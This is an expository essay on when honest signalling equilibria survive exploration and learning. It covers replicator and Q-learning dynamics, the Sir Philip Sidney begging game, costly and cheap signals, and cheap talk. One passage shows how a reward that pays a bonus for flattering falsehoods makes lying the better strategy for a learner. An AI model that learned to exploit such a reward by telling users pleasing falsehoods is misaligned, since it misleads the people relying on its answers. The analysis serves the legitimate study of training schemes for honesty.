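# Honest equilibria that are unstable under exploration and learning

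## Equilibria, attractors and exploration

An honest equilibrium is a state of a game in which agents with private information report it truthfully and none could gain by lying while the others stay honest. Biologists use the idea to explain why parents can trust a begging chick, economists use it to design auctions and surveys, and AI researchers use it to design training schemes in which a model's truthful answers score highest. Researchers in all three fields usually argue for such an equilibrium by writing down the payoffs, supposing that everyone is honest, and checking that a lone liar would do worse.

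That check does not show that agents who start somewhere else and adjust by trial and error will arrive at honesty, or that they will stay there once a few of them experiment. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, argue that biologists have often confused the question of why a behaviour persists with the question of how it came about. A proof that no mutant can invade a population bears on why the population persists, but does not show that it was likely to evolve. Huttegger and Zollman's main example is signalling, where researchers took an answer to the first question as an answer to both.

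### Players, strategies and equilibria

In the simplest communication game, a sender knows some fact, such as how hungry it is, and sends a message to a receiver. The receiver sees the message but not the fact, and then acts. A sender's strategy specifies a message for every fact the sender might learn, and a receiver's strategy specifies an action for every message that could arrive, including messages that nobody ever sends. A sender's strategy is honest if its messages report the facts truthfully. If messages have no meaning fixed in advance, honesty means that the sender uses a different message for each fact and receivers interpret each message correctly.

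A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone, though a player who switches may do exactly as well as before. In a strict equilibrium, any player who switches alone does worse.

A population that starts very close to a Nash equilibrium can still move away from it. Huttegger and Zollman give an example with two strategies, A and B, in which a pair of players earn 1 each if both play B and nothing otherwise. Everybody playing A is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone B-player still earns nothing. But once there are a few B-players, they sometimes meet one another and earn 1, while A-players always earn 0. B then spreads, slowly at first and then quickly, and the population never returns to A.

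An attractor of a learning or evolutionary process is a state, or a set of states, to which the process returns after any small disturbance. A neutrally stable state does not push the process away after a small disturbance, but does not pull it back either, so chance can carry the process somewhere else. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the process ends at that attractor.

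### The replicator equation

Applying these terms takes a model of change. The standard one is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Write xᵢ for the share that uses strategy i, uᵢ for the payoff that strategy i currently earns, ū for the population's average payoff, and a prime for the rate of change over time. Then

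xᵢ' = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

This version suits a single population whose members take turns at both roles, as animals do when they give and hear alarm calls. If senders and receivers are separate groups, each group has its own equation:

xᵢ' = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) for the senders,

yⱼ' = yⱼ(vⱼ − v̄) for the receivers.

Here yⱼ is the share of receivers who use strategy j, and vⱼ and v̄ are the receivers' payoffs. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, recommends the two-population form for signals between species. In this form, a sender's payoff depends only on what the receivers are doing, and a receiver's only on what the senders are doing.

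The equation began in biology, but it also describes learning. Let xᵢ be the probability with which a single learner picks action i. Under multiplicative weights, a common learning rule, the learner multiplies the weight of each action by a factor that grows with its payoff, say 1 + δuᵢ for a small step size δ, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The probability of action i changes in one step by

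δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū) / (1 + δū).

As δ shrinks, the denominator approaches 1, leaving the replicator equation. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) derives the same limit from natural selection between generations and from a model in which people copy whoever is doing better. It also shows that results about the replicator equation may not hold when steps are large. In a simple game where a choice's payoff falls as more people make it, the replicator dynamics always settle down, but an exponential form of multiplicative weights becomes unstable and usually chaotic once its steps are large enough.

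Q-learning needs one more term. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and mostly picks the highest. In the version that theorists like best, it picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the estimate divided by a temperature τ, so that a high temperature means nearly random choice and a low one means nearly always taking the action that looks best. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out the small-step limit:

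xᵢ' = (xᵢ/τ)(uᵢ − ū) − xᵢ(log xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ log xⱼ).

The left-hand part is the replicator equation, sped up or slowed down by the temperature. The right-hand part ignores payoffs altogether. It takes probability away from common actions and gives it to rare ones, and so pushes the learner towards choosing at random. (The formula is exact for a variant that in effect updates all the estimates at once, and approximate for ordinary Q-learning.)

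Biologists would recognise that extra push as mutation, meaning random switching between strategies regardless of payoff. For a single learner, the counterpart is exploration, which means deliberately trying actions that do not currently look best. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) interprets the same term both ways, which is why a result about mutation in animals can be relevant to a training run. Without such a term, a strategy such as honesty can never return under the replicator equation once its share of the population reaches zero.

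### Why strictness decides

In games between separate populations, a state is an attractor of the replicator dynamics exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019) restate this result from the earlier literature in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*. "Attractor" here means a single asymptotically stable point, so a population that starts close to it stays close and converges to it.

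At a strict equilibrium, every unused strategy earns less than the strategy in use by a positive margin. Payoffs change continuously, so a margin remains close to the equilibrium, and the share of each intruding strategy shrinks exponentially.

For the other direction, suppose that all senders use one strategy and all receivers another, and that some second sender strategy does just as well. Move a few senders over to it. The receivers have not changed, so the two groups of senders still earn the same and neither grows. The receivers all share one strategy, so nothing can grow among them either. The disturbed state is therefore a resting place of its own, and the population has no reason to go back. (Equilibria in which players randomise fail the test as well, for a different reason.)

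Within one population, strict equilibria still attract, but *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that other states can too. The textbook example is animals fighting over food. Fighting is beneficial when it is rare but too harmful when it is common, so the population settles at a mixture of fighting and not fighting, which is not a strict equilibrium.

A version of the two-population test holds under more realistic conditions. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, proved it for a broad family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. Even when learners see only the payoff of the action they took and must explore to find out about the rest, an equilibrium is stable and attracting, with a probability as close to one as desired, if and only if it is strict. Poorer information therefore does not make fewer equilibria stable. Cauvin,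 Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, found the same equivalence when random shocks continually disturb the learners' payoffs.

Communication games are full of ties, which is a problem for honesty. If every sender sends message 1, a receiver's plan for message 2 has no effect on anyone's payoff, so receivers with different plans for message 2 do equally well. Moves that nobody reaches create ties in the same way. Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, give the example of a newcomer who stays out of a market because the incumbent would start a price war. As long as the newcomer stays out, incumbents who would fight and incumbents who would give way earn the same. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, conclude more generally that games with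 several stages and distinct roles typically have no strict equilibrium, because there are nearly always plans that differ only in situations that never come up.

An honest equilibrium can be stable if senders use every message and each message calls for a different response. Every part of every plan then comes into play, so a player who changes their plan does worse. Many honest equilibria don't meet these conditions, because honesty often depends on a penalty for lying, which players don't see when nobody lies.

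A set of states can be an attractor even when none of its members is one. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) shows that the groups of pure strategies (strategies without randomising) with this property are those that no player can leave on their own without a loss. Learners near such a group end up playing its strategies or mixtures of them, but are not guaranteed to settle on one. This may be enough stability if every outcome in the group is honest, but it gives little assurance of honesty if some are dishonest.

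### A worked example

Even a strict honest equilibrium can be fragile. Take one population whose members meet in pairs. An honest agent earns 1 if its partner is honest too and 0 if its partner lies. A liar earns 0.8 whoever it meets. If x is the honest share, honesty earns x on average and lying earns 0.8, so honesty beats lying by x − 0.8, and the replicator equation becomes

x' = x(1 − x)(x − 0.8).

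Universal honesty is a strict equilibrium, since a lone liar would earn 0.8 instead of 1, and it is the best outcome for everybody. But universal lying is also a strict equilibrium, because a lone honest agent would earn 0 instead of 0.8. The two basins of attraction meet at x = 0.8, so a population that starts 79% honest ends up with no honest agents.

Now let each agent also switch strategy at rate m, whatever the payoffs. Liars turn honest at a total rate of m(1 − x), honest agents turn to lying at a total rate of mx, and the difference gives

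x' = x(1 − x)(x − 0.8) + m(1 − 2x).

Near full honesty, switching supplies new liars at a rate of about m, and selection removes them at about 0.2 times their share. The two balance when liars make up roughly m/0.2 of the population. At m = 0.005 this rule of thumb gives 2.5%, and solving the equation exactly gives 2.8%. The honest state has survived, slightly soiled. As m rises further, though, the honest state and the dividing line move towards each other:

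| Switching rate m | Honest share in the honest state | Honest share at the dividing line | Honest share in the lying state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 97.2% | 82.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.010 | 92.8% | 86.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.012 | no such state | no such line | 1.5% |

The two equilibria meet and disappear at about m = 0.0113, when the honest share is about 89%. Above that rate there is no honest state, and the population moves to lying from any starting point. A small increase in m can therefore take the population from mostly honest to almost entirely dishonest. Lowering m again does not restore honesty, because the lying state is also an attractor at low rates.

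When m = 0.012 and the honest share is 89%, the share falls by only about 0.0005 per unit of time, so an observer could easily mistake the decline for an equilibrium.

Bauer and colleagues prove that every strict equilibrium has an attractor close to it when mutation is weak enough. The threshold depends on the game, and it can be very low when honesty has only a small payoff advantage.

A similar limit applies to two identical Q-learners playing this game, each honest with the same probability x. Under the Q-learning equation with this game's payoffs, an honest state exists only up to a temperature of about 0.051. The learners are still honest about 95% of the time just below that limit, but just above it they drift to lying almost always.

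The analysis so far leaves out chance. In a small population, or with a few learners, a run of chance switches can carry play across the dividing line even when m is low. Garrido-Merchán studies a similar game, in which two hunters earn 4 each for catching a stag together and 3 each if both hunt hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 1. The players revise their choices one at a time and usually pick the better reply. With moderate noise, they spend about 12% of their time hunting the stag together and 85% hunting hares. As the noise shrinks, the share of time on hares approaches 100%. The long-run outcome depends on how much a player would lose if the other made a mistake. By that measure, lying is much safer than honesty in the honesty game, since a player who deviates alone from lying loses 0.8 and one who deviates alone from honesty loses only 0.2.

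### Four ways for honesty to fail

In the worked example, honesty is an attractor with a small basin. Agents who are already honest will tolerate some disturbance, but most starting points lead elsewhere, and moderate noise is enough to dislodge the population. The definition of a strict equilibrium sets no minimum size for its basin. Huttegger and Zollman report that in a well-known model of begging between relatives, honest signalling is the only strict equilibrium, yet most starting populations end up elsewhere when the interests of the two sides differ much.

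Random drift between strategies that earn the same payoff can also destabilize an honest equilibrium. Suppose that a liar gains 1 from a lenient receiver and loses 3 to a receiver who punishes lies, while an honest sender gets 0 either way. If p is the share of receivers who would punish, lying earns 1 − 4p on average, so honesty is the better choice when p is above a quarter. But if everyone is honest, punishers and lenient receivers earn the same, so selection doesn't keep p above a quarter. It can drift for a long time without any visible effect, until it falls below a quarter and lying becomes the better choice.

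Exploration breaks such a tie, in a direction that depends on how punishing liars affects the receiver's payoff, which an equilibrium proof may well leave out. At any time, a few exploring senders will be lying. If punishing them lowers the receiver's payoff, lenient receivers do slightly better and p falls. If catching a liar brings a reward, the same few lies keep punishers in the population. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) makes the general point that selection doesn't favor any equilibrium within a tied set, so small forces such as mutation and drift often decide the outcome.

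In other games the only equilibrium is a mixture in which senders lie some of the time and receivers check some of the time, and learners may circle around it forever. When lying is common, receivers gain by checking, and once checking is common, senders no longer gain by lying. Lying then becomes rare, so receivers stop checking and lying returns. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, and its replicator dynamics follow closed loops around the equilibrium without getting any closer to it.

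Real learning rules can move players away from an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 on rock-paper-scissors. After two thousand steps, the players' distance from the equilibrium, on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, had grown from 0.036 to 1.2. Cauvin and colleagues show that random shocks also drive such games outwards on average, towards states in which players hardly randomise at all. The average payoff can stay flat throughout, so a plot of reward over time would look the same as if the players had converged. A little mutation tends to help. Bauer and colleagues report that in matching pennies, the two-choice version of this kind of game, mutation turns the endless loops into a path that converges to the equilibrium.

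The last kind of failure is a mismatch between the payoffs that a proof of honesty assumes and the reward that the learner receives, rather than a true instability. In the worked example, suppose the reward includes a bonus b for lying, perhaps because whoever gives the reward likes flattering falsehoods. Honesty then beats lying by x − 0.8 − b. With b = 0.1, the dividing line moves from 80% to 90%. With any b above 0.2, a lone liar in an otherwise honest population does better than everyone else, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium of the game the learner is playing, although the proof is still correct for the game it assumed. Only a change in the reward would fix this, because less exploration or a smaller step size would leave the bonus in place.

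### When exploration helps

Exploration disturbs bad states as readily as good ones. Communication games nearly always have pooling equilibria, in which every type of sender sends the same message, so the message conveys no information. Theorists call this babbling when messages are free. Receivers ignore the message because they learn nothing from it, and senders have no reason to change because receivers ignore them. A population can stay in this state indefinitely if nobody tries anything new.

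Random trials can help a population escape an inefficient signalling system. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes simulations in which children learn a signalling system from their parents, with occasional mistakes. Many populations got stuck with ambiguous signals, but fewer did as the rate of mistakes rose. In *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013) proved that in finite populations whose members share the same interests, play stays within efficient communication systems in the long run if agents imitate the most successful and mutate only rarely. In large populations, according to Skyrms, a little mutation can help signalling evolve but does not always do so.

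Switching can eliminate a lying equilibrium as well as an honest one. Suppose that lying in the worked example has a payoff of 0.2 instead of 0.8, so that honesty does better once more than a fifth of the population is honest. Without switching, a population of liars stays that way. Once m passes 0.0113, the same rate as before, the lying state disappears and the population settles at about 98.5% honesty from any starting point.

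## Begging for food: the Sir Philip Sidney game

Hungry and well-fed chicks both gain from another mouthful, so both have a reason to beg, and a parent that cannot tell them apart has a reason to ignore them. Yet offspring do beg, the needier ones generally beg harder, and parents respond. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that such signals stay honest because they burden the sender so much that only a truthful animal gains by sending one. In 1991 the biologist John Maynard Smith turned the idea into a small game, which he named after Sir Philip Sidney, an Elizabethan soldier and poet. In the story behind the game, as summarised in the University of Maryland's *Sir Philip Sydney Game*, a wounded officer must either give his last water to a begging wounded soldier or keep it for himself. Biologists usually apply the game to a parent and its young.

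### The game and its honest equilibrium

Kane and Zollman (2015) describe the game in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*. A child is needy with probability p and healthy otherwise. It knows its own state and either begs at cost c or stays silent at no cost. The parent sees only whether the child begged, then either gives it some food or keeps the food.

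A child that gets the food has a fitness of 1, whether it is needy or healthy, minus any fitness it loses by begging. Without the food, a needy child has a fitness of 1 − a and a healthy one 1 − b. Since a is larger than b, the needy child gains more from the food. The parent has a fitness of 1 if it keeps the food and 1 − d if it gives the food away.

A parent that cared only about its own fitness would never give. But parent and child share genes, so each player's payoff is its own fitness plus k times the other's, where k is their relatedness. Feeding a needy child therefore changes the parent's payoff by ka − d, and feeding a healthy one changes it by kb − d. The parent wants to feed the needy child and not the healthy one if

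b ≤ d/k ≤ a.

A child that wins the food gains a or b for itself, but it also loses kd because its parent is worse off. If parents feed beggars and nobody else, begging is worth a − kd − c to a needy child and b − kd − c to a healthy one. Honest begging is an equilibrium when the needy child doesn't lose by begging and the healthy child doesn't gain by it:

a ≥ c + kd ≥ b.

Suppose that a = 0.8, b = 0.5, d = 0.3, k = 0.5 and p = 0.2. Then d/k is 0.6, which lies between b and a, so parents want to feed only the needy. A healthy child would still gain 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from being fed, so begging must cost at least 0.35 to keep healthy children honest. If it cost more than 0.65, even needy children would stop begging.

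At a cost of 0.4, every departure from honesty hurts whoever makes it. A healthy child that begs loses 0.05, and a needy child that stays silent loses 0.25. A parent loses 0.1 by refusing a needy beggar and 0.05 by feeding a silent child. The equilibrium is therefore strict, and an attractor of the replicator dynamics. (At a cost of exactly 0.35, a healthy child would do equally well by begging, and this guarantee would lapse.)

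So the handicap principle does explain how honest begging could persist. It has more trouble explaining how honest begging could start.

### Why most populations miss it

In 2010, Huttegger and Zollman measured the honest state's basin of attraction by running the two-population replicator dynamics from random mixtures of strategies. In some of the cases with a conflict of interest, fewer than 20% of the starting populations became honest, and pooling was the more likely outcome. Even when parent and child are clones (k = 1) and so have the same interests, pooling remains a problem if need is very common or very rare.

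Kane and Zollman tested whether this result depended on the numbers chosen. They drew 1,000 random games in which honest begging was an equilibrium, started each from 1,000 random populations, and let each population evolve for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, extremely few populations evolved honest begging. More tended to do so when begging reduced the beggar's chance of survival less, and honesty was hard to reach unless this reduction was close to the smallest that would support it.

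These results depend on how the parameters and starting strategies were sampled. Kane and Zollman drew each parameter uniformly between 0 and 1, subject to the conditions for honesty, but parameters in nature may be distributed differently. A species in which begging is new would also start from silence rather than from a random mixture of strategies. In the worked example, we can calculate how hard it is for a population to move away from silence.

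If no child ever begs, a parent has to treat all children alike. The food is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56 to the average child, or 0.28 to the parent after multiplying by k. The parent loses 0.3 by giving it, so parents keep the food. (If need were more common or parents lost less by giving food, they would feed every child instead, which is also a pooling equilibrium.) Because no child begs, parents that would feed a beggar do exactly as well as parents that never feed anyone, and the population can rest at many mixtures of the two.

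Now let one needy child beg. It pays c for certain and gains a − kd only if it meets a parent that responds. Begging pays if the share of responsive parents is above

c/(a − kd).

At a cost of 0.4, that is 0.4/0.65, or about 62%. The cost that deters healthy children from lying also deters needy ones from starting to beg. This supports Huttegger and Zollman's main objection to the handicap explanation, which is that a cost probably isn't the reason honesty exists if it makes honesty stable only by making it hard to evolve.

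Huttegger and Zollman credit Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann with noticing that honest signalling can leave both parent and child worse off than no signalling at all. In the worked example, only the parent is worse off. Its average payoff falls from 1.22 in the silent state to 1.20 in the honest one, because half of the child's begging cost counts against the parent. The child's average payoff rises from 0.94 to 0.99.

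### The hybrid equilibrium

Suppose instead that begging lowers a child's payoff by only 0.1. If parents fed every beggar, healthy children would beg too. Parents would then stop feeding beggars, since four in five would be healthy. Once begging no longer got them fed, healthy children would stop, so only the needy would beg, and parents would have a reason to feed beggars again.

The game can have a hybrid equilibrium, in which needy children always beg and healthy ones sometimes do, so begging conveys some information about need. Parents sometimes feed a child that begs and never feed a silent one. For both sides to keep mixing, healthy children must be indifferent between begging and staying silent, and parents must be indifferent between feeding and not feeding a child that begs.

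For a healthy child, let q be the chance that a parent responds to begging. Begging gains b − kd with probability q and costs c for certain, so the child is indifferent when

q(b − kd) = c, which gives q = 0.1/0.35, or about 29%.

For a parent, let x be the chance that a beggar is needy. Feeding a beggar is worth k times the average value of the food to it, and costs d. The parent is indifferent when

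k[xa + (1 − x)b] = d, which gives x = (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1/3.

If a share n of healthy children beg, needy children make up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8n) of all beggars, which equals one third when n is 0.5. So half of the healthy children beg falsely, and parents respond to about 29% of begging.

| State | Needy children fed | Healthy children fed | Child's average payoff | Parent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
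| Silence | 0% | 0% | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Honest begging, cost 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| Hybrid, cost 0.1 | 29% | 14% | 0.96 | 1.19 |

Begging still carries some information in the hybrid state, since a child who begs has a 33% chance of being needy, compared with 20% for all children. The rate of lying doesn't depend on the cost of begging, because that cost doesn't enter the parent's calculation. If the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3, half of the healthy children still beg, but parents respond to 86% of begging instead of 29%. The hybrid equilibrium gives way to an honest one only when the cost passes 0.35.

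The hybrid state is much easier to reach from silence. At a signal cost of 0.1, a needy child gains by begging once 15% of parents would respond, while a healthy child gains only above 29%. Between those levels, only needy children beg, so parents do well by responding and more of them do. Once the share passes 29%, healthy children start begging too.

In their random games, Kane and Zollman found that the hybrid was considerably more likely to evolve at low costs than honesty was at high ones. It did best when begging was cheap but not nearly free. As the cost approaches zero, so does the share of begging that parents answer, and the hybrid becomes hard to distinguish from silence. (Messages that cost nothing at all need other reasons to be believed, which the next section takes up.)

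The hybrid is not a strict equilibrium, and under the plain replicator dynamics it is only neutrally stable. A population containing only the four strategies in the mixture circles the equilibrium in closed loops. Other strategies die out when they are rare, so nearby populations move towards these loops without settling at the equilibrium.

As in matching pennies, a little mutation turns the loops into inward spirals, which end at a true attractor close to the hybrid. Kane and Zollman note that mutation also makes the hybrid a more significant evolutionary outcome in a similar game.

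Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, simulated individual animals, including the random noise found in real evolution. Populations still moved toward the hybrid equilibrium, but instead of settling there they oscillated around it, often drastically. A biologist who sampled such a population once could find much more or much less lying than the equilibrium predicts. Kane and Zollman add that a hybrid may look like honest signalling with some noise unless researchers use the right statistical tests. They suggest looking for variation both in how the young signal and in how readily parents respond.

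The parent's one-third rule also helps to show why exploration makes silence harder to break. If a learning child occasionally begs at random, hungry or not, it will be needy on only 20% of those occasions. That is below one third, so parents lose by responding.

Mutation between inherited strategies can instead help honesty to start. Suppose mutation supplies equal small numbers of young that beg only when needy, only when healthy, or always. As long as parents ignore begging, it only lowers the fitness of the young that beg. Those that beg only when needy disappear most slowly, because need is rare and they seldom beg. Once new mutants arrive as fast as selection removes the old ones, 40% of begging comes from needy young, and parents gain fitness by responding. Whether exploration helps honesty to start therefore depends on whether the stray begging is connected with need.

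### A choice between cheap and costly begging

So far, the honest equilibrium has belonged to a game with costly begging and the hybrid equilibrium to a game with low-cost begging. Many animals can signal in several ways, so Kane and Zollman gave the child both a low-cost signal and a costly one. In the worked example, these could cost 0.1 and 0.4.

The game then has an honest equilibrium that uses only the more costly signal and a hybrid that uses only the less costly one. Kane and Zollman again drew 1,000 random games, and they followed populations for 50,000 generations because evolution near the hybrid is slow. In the vast majority of games, more starting populations reached the hybrid than reached honesty. Honesty was the more common outcome only when both signals had very low costs and the more costly one was barely costly enough to deter lying.

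The second signal also weakens the honest equilibrium, which is no longer strict. Nobody sends the second signal at this equilibrium, so parents that would respond to it do just as well as parents that wouldn't. If the share of parents that would respond drifts above 29%, healthy children gain by using the second signal to lie.

Exploration breaks this tie in favour of honesty. Most of the children who try the cheap signal at random are healthy, so parents that respond to these children do worse.

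All these simulations assume animals have only a few discrete options. Kane and Zollman acknowledge that little is known about whether anything like a hybrid exists when need and begging vary continuously.

### Q-learners that had nothing to signal

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) replaced evolving populations with pairs of Q-learners, a beneficiary and a donor. The beneficiary could send no signal, a weak signal (cost 0.25) or a strong one (cost 0.75), and the donor could give or keep a resource. Each learner's reward was its inclusive fitness, which is its own payoff plus relatedness times the other's, as in Maynard Smith's game.

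Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran 1,000 pairs of agents for each of three sets of payoffs, and each pair played 500 rounds. Both agents acted at random for the first 50 rounds. After that, the chance of a random action was 2 divided by the number of rounds played, so it fell from 4% to 0.4%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also varied how fast the agents learned and how much weight the agents gave to future rewards. Fast learning with little weight on the future worked best, and the percentages below come from those settings.

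The beneficiary's most common strategy was never to signal. The donor usually learned to keep the resource under the first set of payoffs and to give it without being asked under the other two. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling.

The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. In each run, the beneficiary was either always in need or never in need, so a signal had nothing to convey. The learners' design would also have been an obstacle, because each one chose its action based on what both players had done in the previous round. The beneficiary therefore couldn't learn to signal only when in need, and the donor couldn't learn to give in response to a signal in the current round.

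The payoffs rule out honest signalling as well. In Kane and Zollman's notation, a is 1 in all three sets, and the rest works out as follows:

| k | b | d | d/k | Donor's best action | Beneficiary learned never to signal | Donor learned its best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | always keep | 83.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 | always give | 46.1% | 94.6% |
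| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.06 | always give | 82.4% | 48.2% |

Honest signalling requires d/k to lie between b and a, which it does in none of the three parameter sets. In the first set, giving is a loss to the donor even if the beneficiary is in need, and in the other two it is a gain even if the beneficiary is not in need. In each set, the donor's best choice is therefore the same whether or not the beneficiary is in need, so the donor has no use for a signal.

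Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue theoretically that signalling only adds a cost. They compare the beneficiary's payoff with and without a signal while holding the donor's action fixed. But the test for a Nash equilibrium holds the donor's *strategy* fixed. If the donor gives only after a signal, signalling changes the donor's action and may increase the beneficiary's payoff despite its cost.

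The study does show that Q-learners can miss the best action even in an easy problem. Under the second set of payoffs, signalling was pure waste, yet fewer than half of the beneficiaries learned never to signal. Under the third, only 48.2% of donors learned always to give, and another 38.5% alternated between giving and keeping. The donors' estimates for the two actions differed by only 0.139 on average, compared with 0.410 under the second set. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that exploring for longer, or reducing exploration more slowly, would give these estimates more time to separate.

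A fair test of honesty would redraw the beneficiary's need each round, show it to the beneficiary, and show the donor the signal before the donor acts. With the payoffs from the worked example, honest signalling would then be an equilibrium. Learners in this experiment couldn't have reached that equilibrium, and the simulations of evolving populations give reason to doubt that learners would often reach it even in a fair test.

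### Making lies costly instead of signals

The condition for honesty, a ≥ c + kd ≥ b, uses the same cost c for healthy and needy children. But the cost to a healthy child deters lying, while the cost to a needy child only has to be low enough that begging is still worthwhile. If the two costs can differ, the worked example needs a cost of at least 0.35 for healthy children and at most 0.65 for needy ones. The cost to needy children could therefore be zero, or even negative if they enjoy begging.

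In an honest population, only needy children beg, so only they lose fitness by begging, and theirs is the only loss a biologist can observe directly. The population stays honest because of the fitness that other children would lose if they begged.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove a general version of this for signals and responses that vary continuously. Let B(z) be a signaller's benefit from obtaining an amount z of a resource, and let ẑ be the amount that the receiver wants to give to a signaller of quality q. Left to itself, the signaller would ask for more than ẑ. Honesty requires a further term T, which describes how signalling changes the signaller's fitness and moves its best choice to ẑ. When benefits and costs simply add up, every such term has the form

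T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − [½B″(ẑ) + ε](z − ẑ)² + …,

where ε is any positive number. The second part cancels the signaller's incentive to ask for a little more. The third ensures that ẑ is the signaller's best choice and not its worst. D(q) is what the signaller pays or receives at the honest equilibrium. It depends on the signaller's quality but not on what it asks for, so it has no effect on the temptation to lie. It can be a cost, zero or a benefit. Free and beneficial honest signals are also possible when costs multiply benefits, although the parts of the formula are then no longer independent.

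Earlier models of begging assumed that begging costs the same whatever the condition of the young, and they seemed to predict a single cost, proportional to what the parent loses by giving. In *One problem, too many solutions*, Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019) dropped that assumption and found a second solution, in which the cost is proportional to what the young gain. Any weighted combination of the two also keeps begging honest, including some in which the cost is negative for certain young. The energy a chick spends on begging therefore reveals little about why its begging is honest, unless researchers also know how the cost varies with the chick's condition.

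This would explain why field biologists have often failed to find the heavy costs that the handicap principle predicts. According to the 2023 paper, begging calls cost far less than many researchers assumed. The peacock's train, the standard example of a handicap, doesn't hinder movement, and males with longer trains take off faster.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two explanations on 196 students in Budapest. Signallers had high or low quality, which receivers couldn't see, and chose between two signals. Every signaller wanted the receiver's resource, worth 1,200 forints, but receivers succeeded only if they gave it to high-quality signallers and withheld it from the others. Depending on the treatment, high-quality signallers paid 100 forints to send the stronger signal, sent it for free or received 100 forints for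 sending it.

The experimenters separately varied the extra cost of choosing the stronger signal over the weaker one. The extra cost was zero in some games, 1,500 forints for everyone in others, and in the rest 1,500 for low-quality signallers but only 200 for high-quality ones. This difference between signallers affected honesty much more than the price that high-quality signallers paid. When it was present, communication was highly honest even if the experimenters paid high-quality signallers to send the stronger signal.

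In the experiment, the uniform extra cost gave neither type of signaller a reason to send the stronger signal, because both types valued the resource equally and the cost exceeded that value. A uniform cost can separate the two types in the Sir Philip Sidney game because needy children value the food more. In both cases, the signal has to be worth its cost to honest signallers but not to liars.

Anyone trying to repair an unstable honest system should therefore make lying costly and keep the cost of honest signals as low as possible. Suppose that in the worked example begging costs healthy children 0.4 and needy children nothing. Lying is as unattractive as before, but the 62% barrier to leaving silence is gone, because a needy child gains from begging as soon as any parents respond. Responding now benefits parents too. The average payoffs rise to 1.07 for the child and 1.24 for the parent,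 both higher than in the silent state.

It is hard to find something that makes lying more costly than telling the truth. In the laboratory, the experimenters knew each signaller's quality and set the prices of signals accordingly. In nature, the difference has to come from the animals' own condition, for instance if a strong male can grow a long train more efficiently than a weak one. It is less obvious why begging should be harder for a well-fed chick than for a hungry one. Számadó and colleagues point out that even where such a difference exists, signallers and receivers may settle at a partly or wholly dishonest equilibrium.

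## Cheap talk when speaker and listener want different things

A begging chick uses energy to call, but an adviser can tell a client to buy or to sell with no effort. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and the listener cannot check them. Since lying is free, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth only if the listener's response to a lie would be worse for the speaker.

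When speaker and listener want different things, the listener sometimes has no reason to believe what the speaker says. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the firm learns nothing. But if speaker and listener want exactly the same outcome, talk is easy to believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the cases in between.

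### Exact messages fail, vague ones can survive

In the standard version of the model, the speaker learns a number x, called the state, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener hears the speaker's message and picks an action y. The listener loses (y − x)², so he wants the action to equal x. The speaker loses (y − x − b)², so she wants the action to equal x + b, where b is called the bias.

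Suppose the bias b is 0.1 and the listener believes every message. A speaker who sees 0.4 wants the action 0.5, and gets it by claiming the state is 0.5. Speakers in almost every other state also gain by overstating the state by 0.1. A smaller bias would only make the lie smaller, so full honesty is not an equilibrium for any positive b.

A vaguer language can be an equilibrium because it leaves no room for small lies. Suppose the speaker has only two messages, "low" for states below some boundary t and "high" for states above it. A listener who hears "low" picks the middle of the lower interval, t/2, and one who hears "high" picks (1 + t)/2. Speakers just at the boundary must find the two responses equally good, which means that their favourite action, t + b, lies halfway between them:

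t + b = ½[t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A speaker at 0.2 wants the action 0.3. Telling the truth leads to 0.15, which is too low by 0.15, while lying leads to 0.65, which is too high by 0.35, so the speaker tells the truth.

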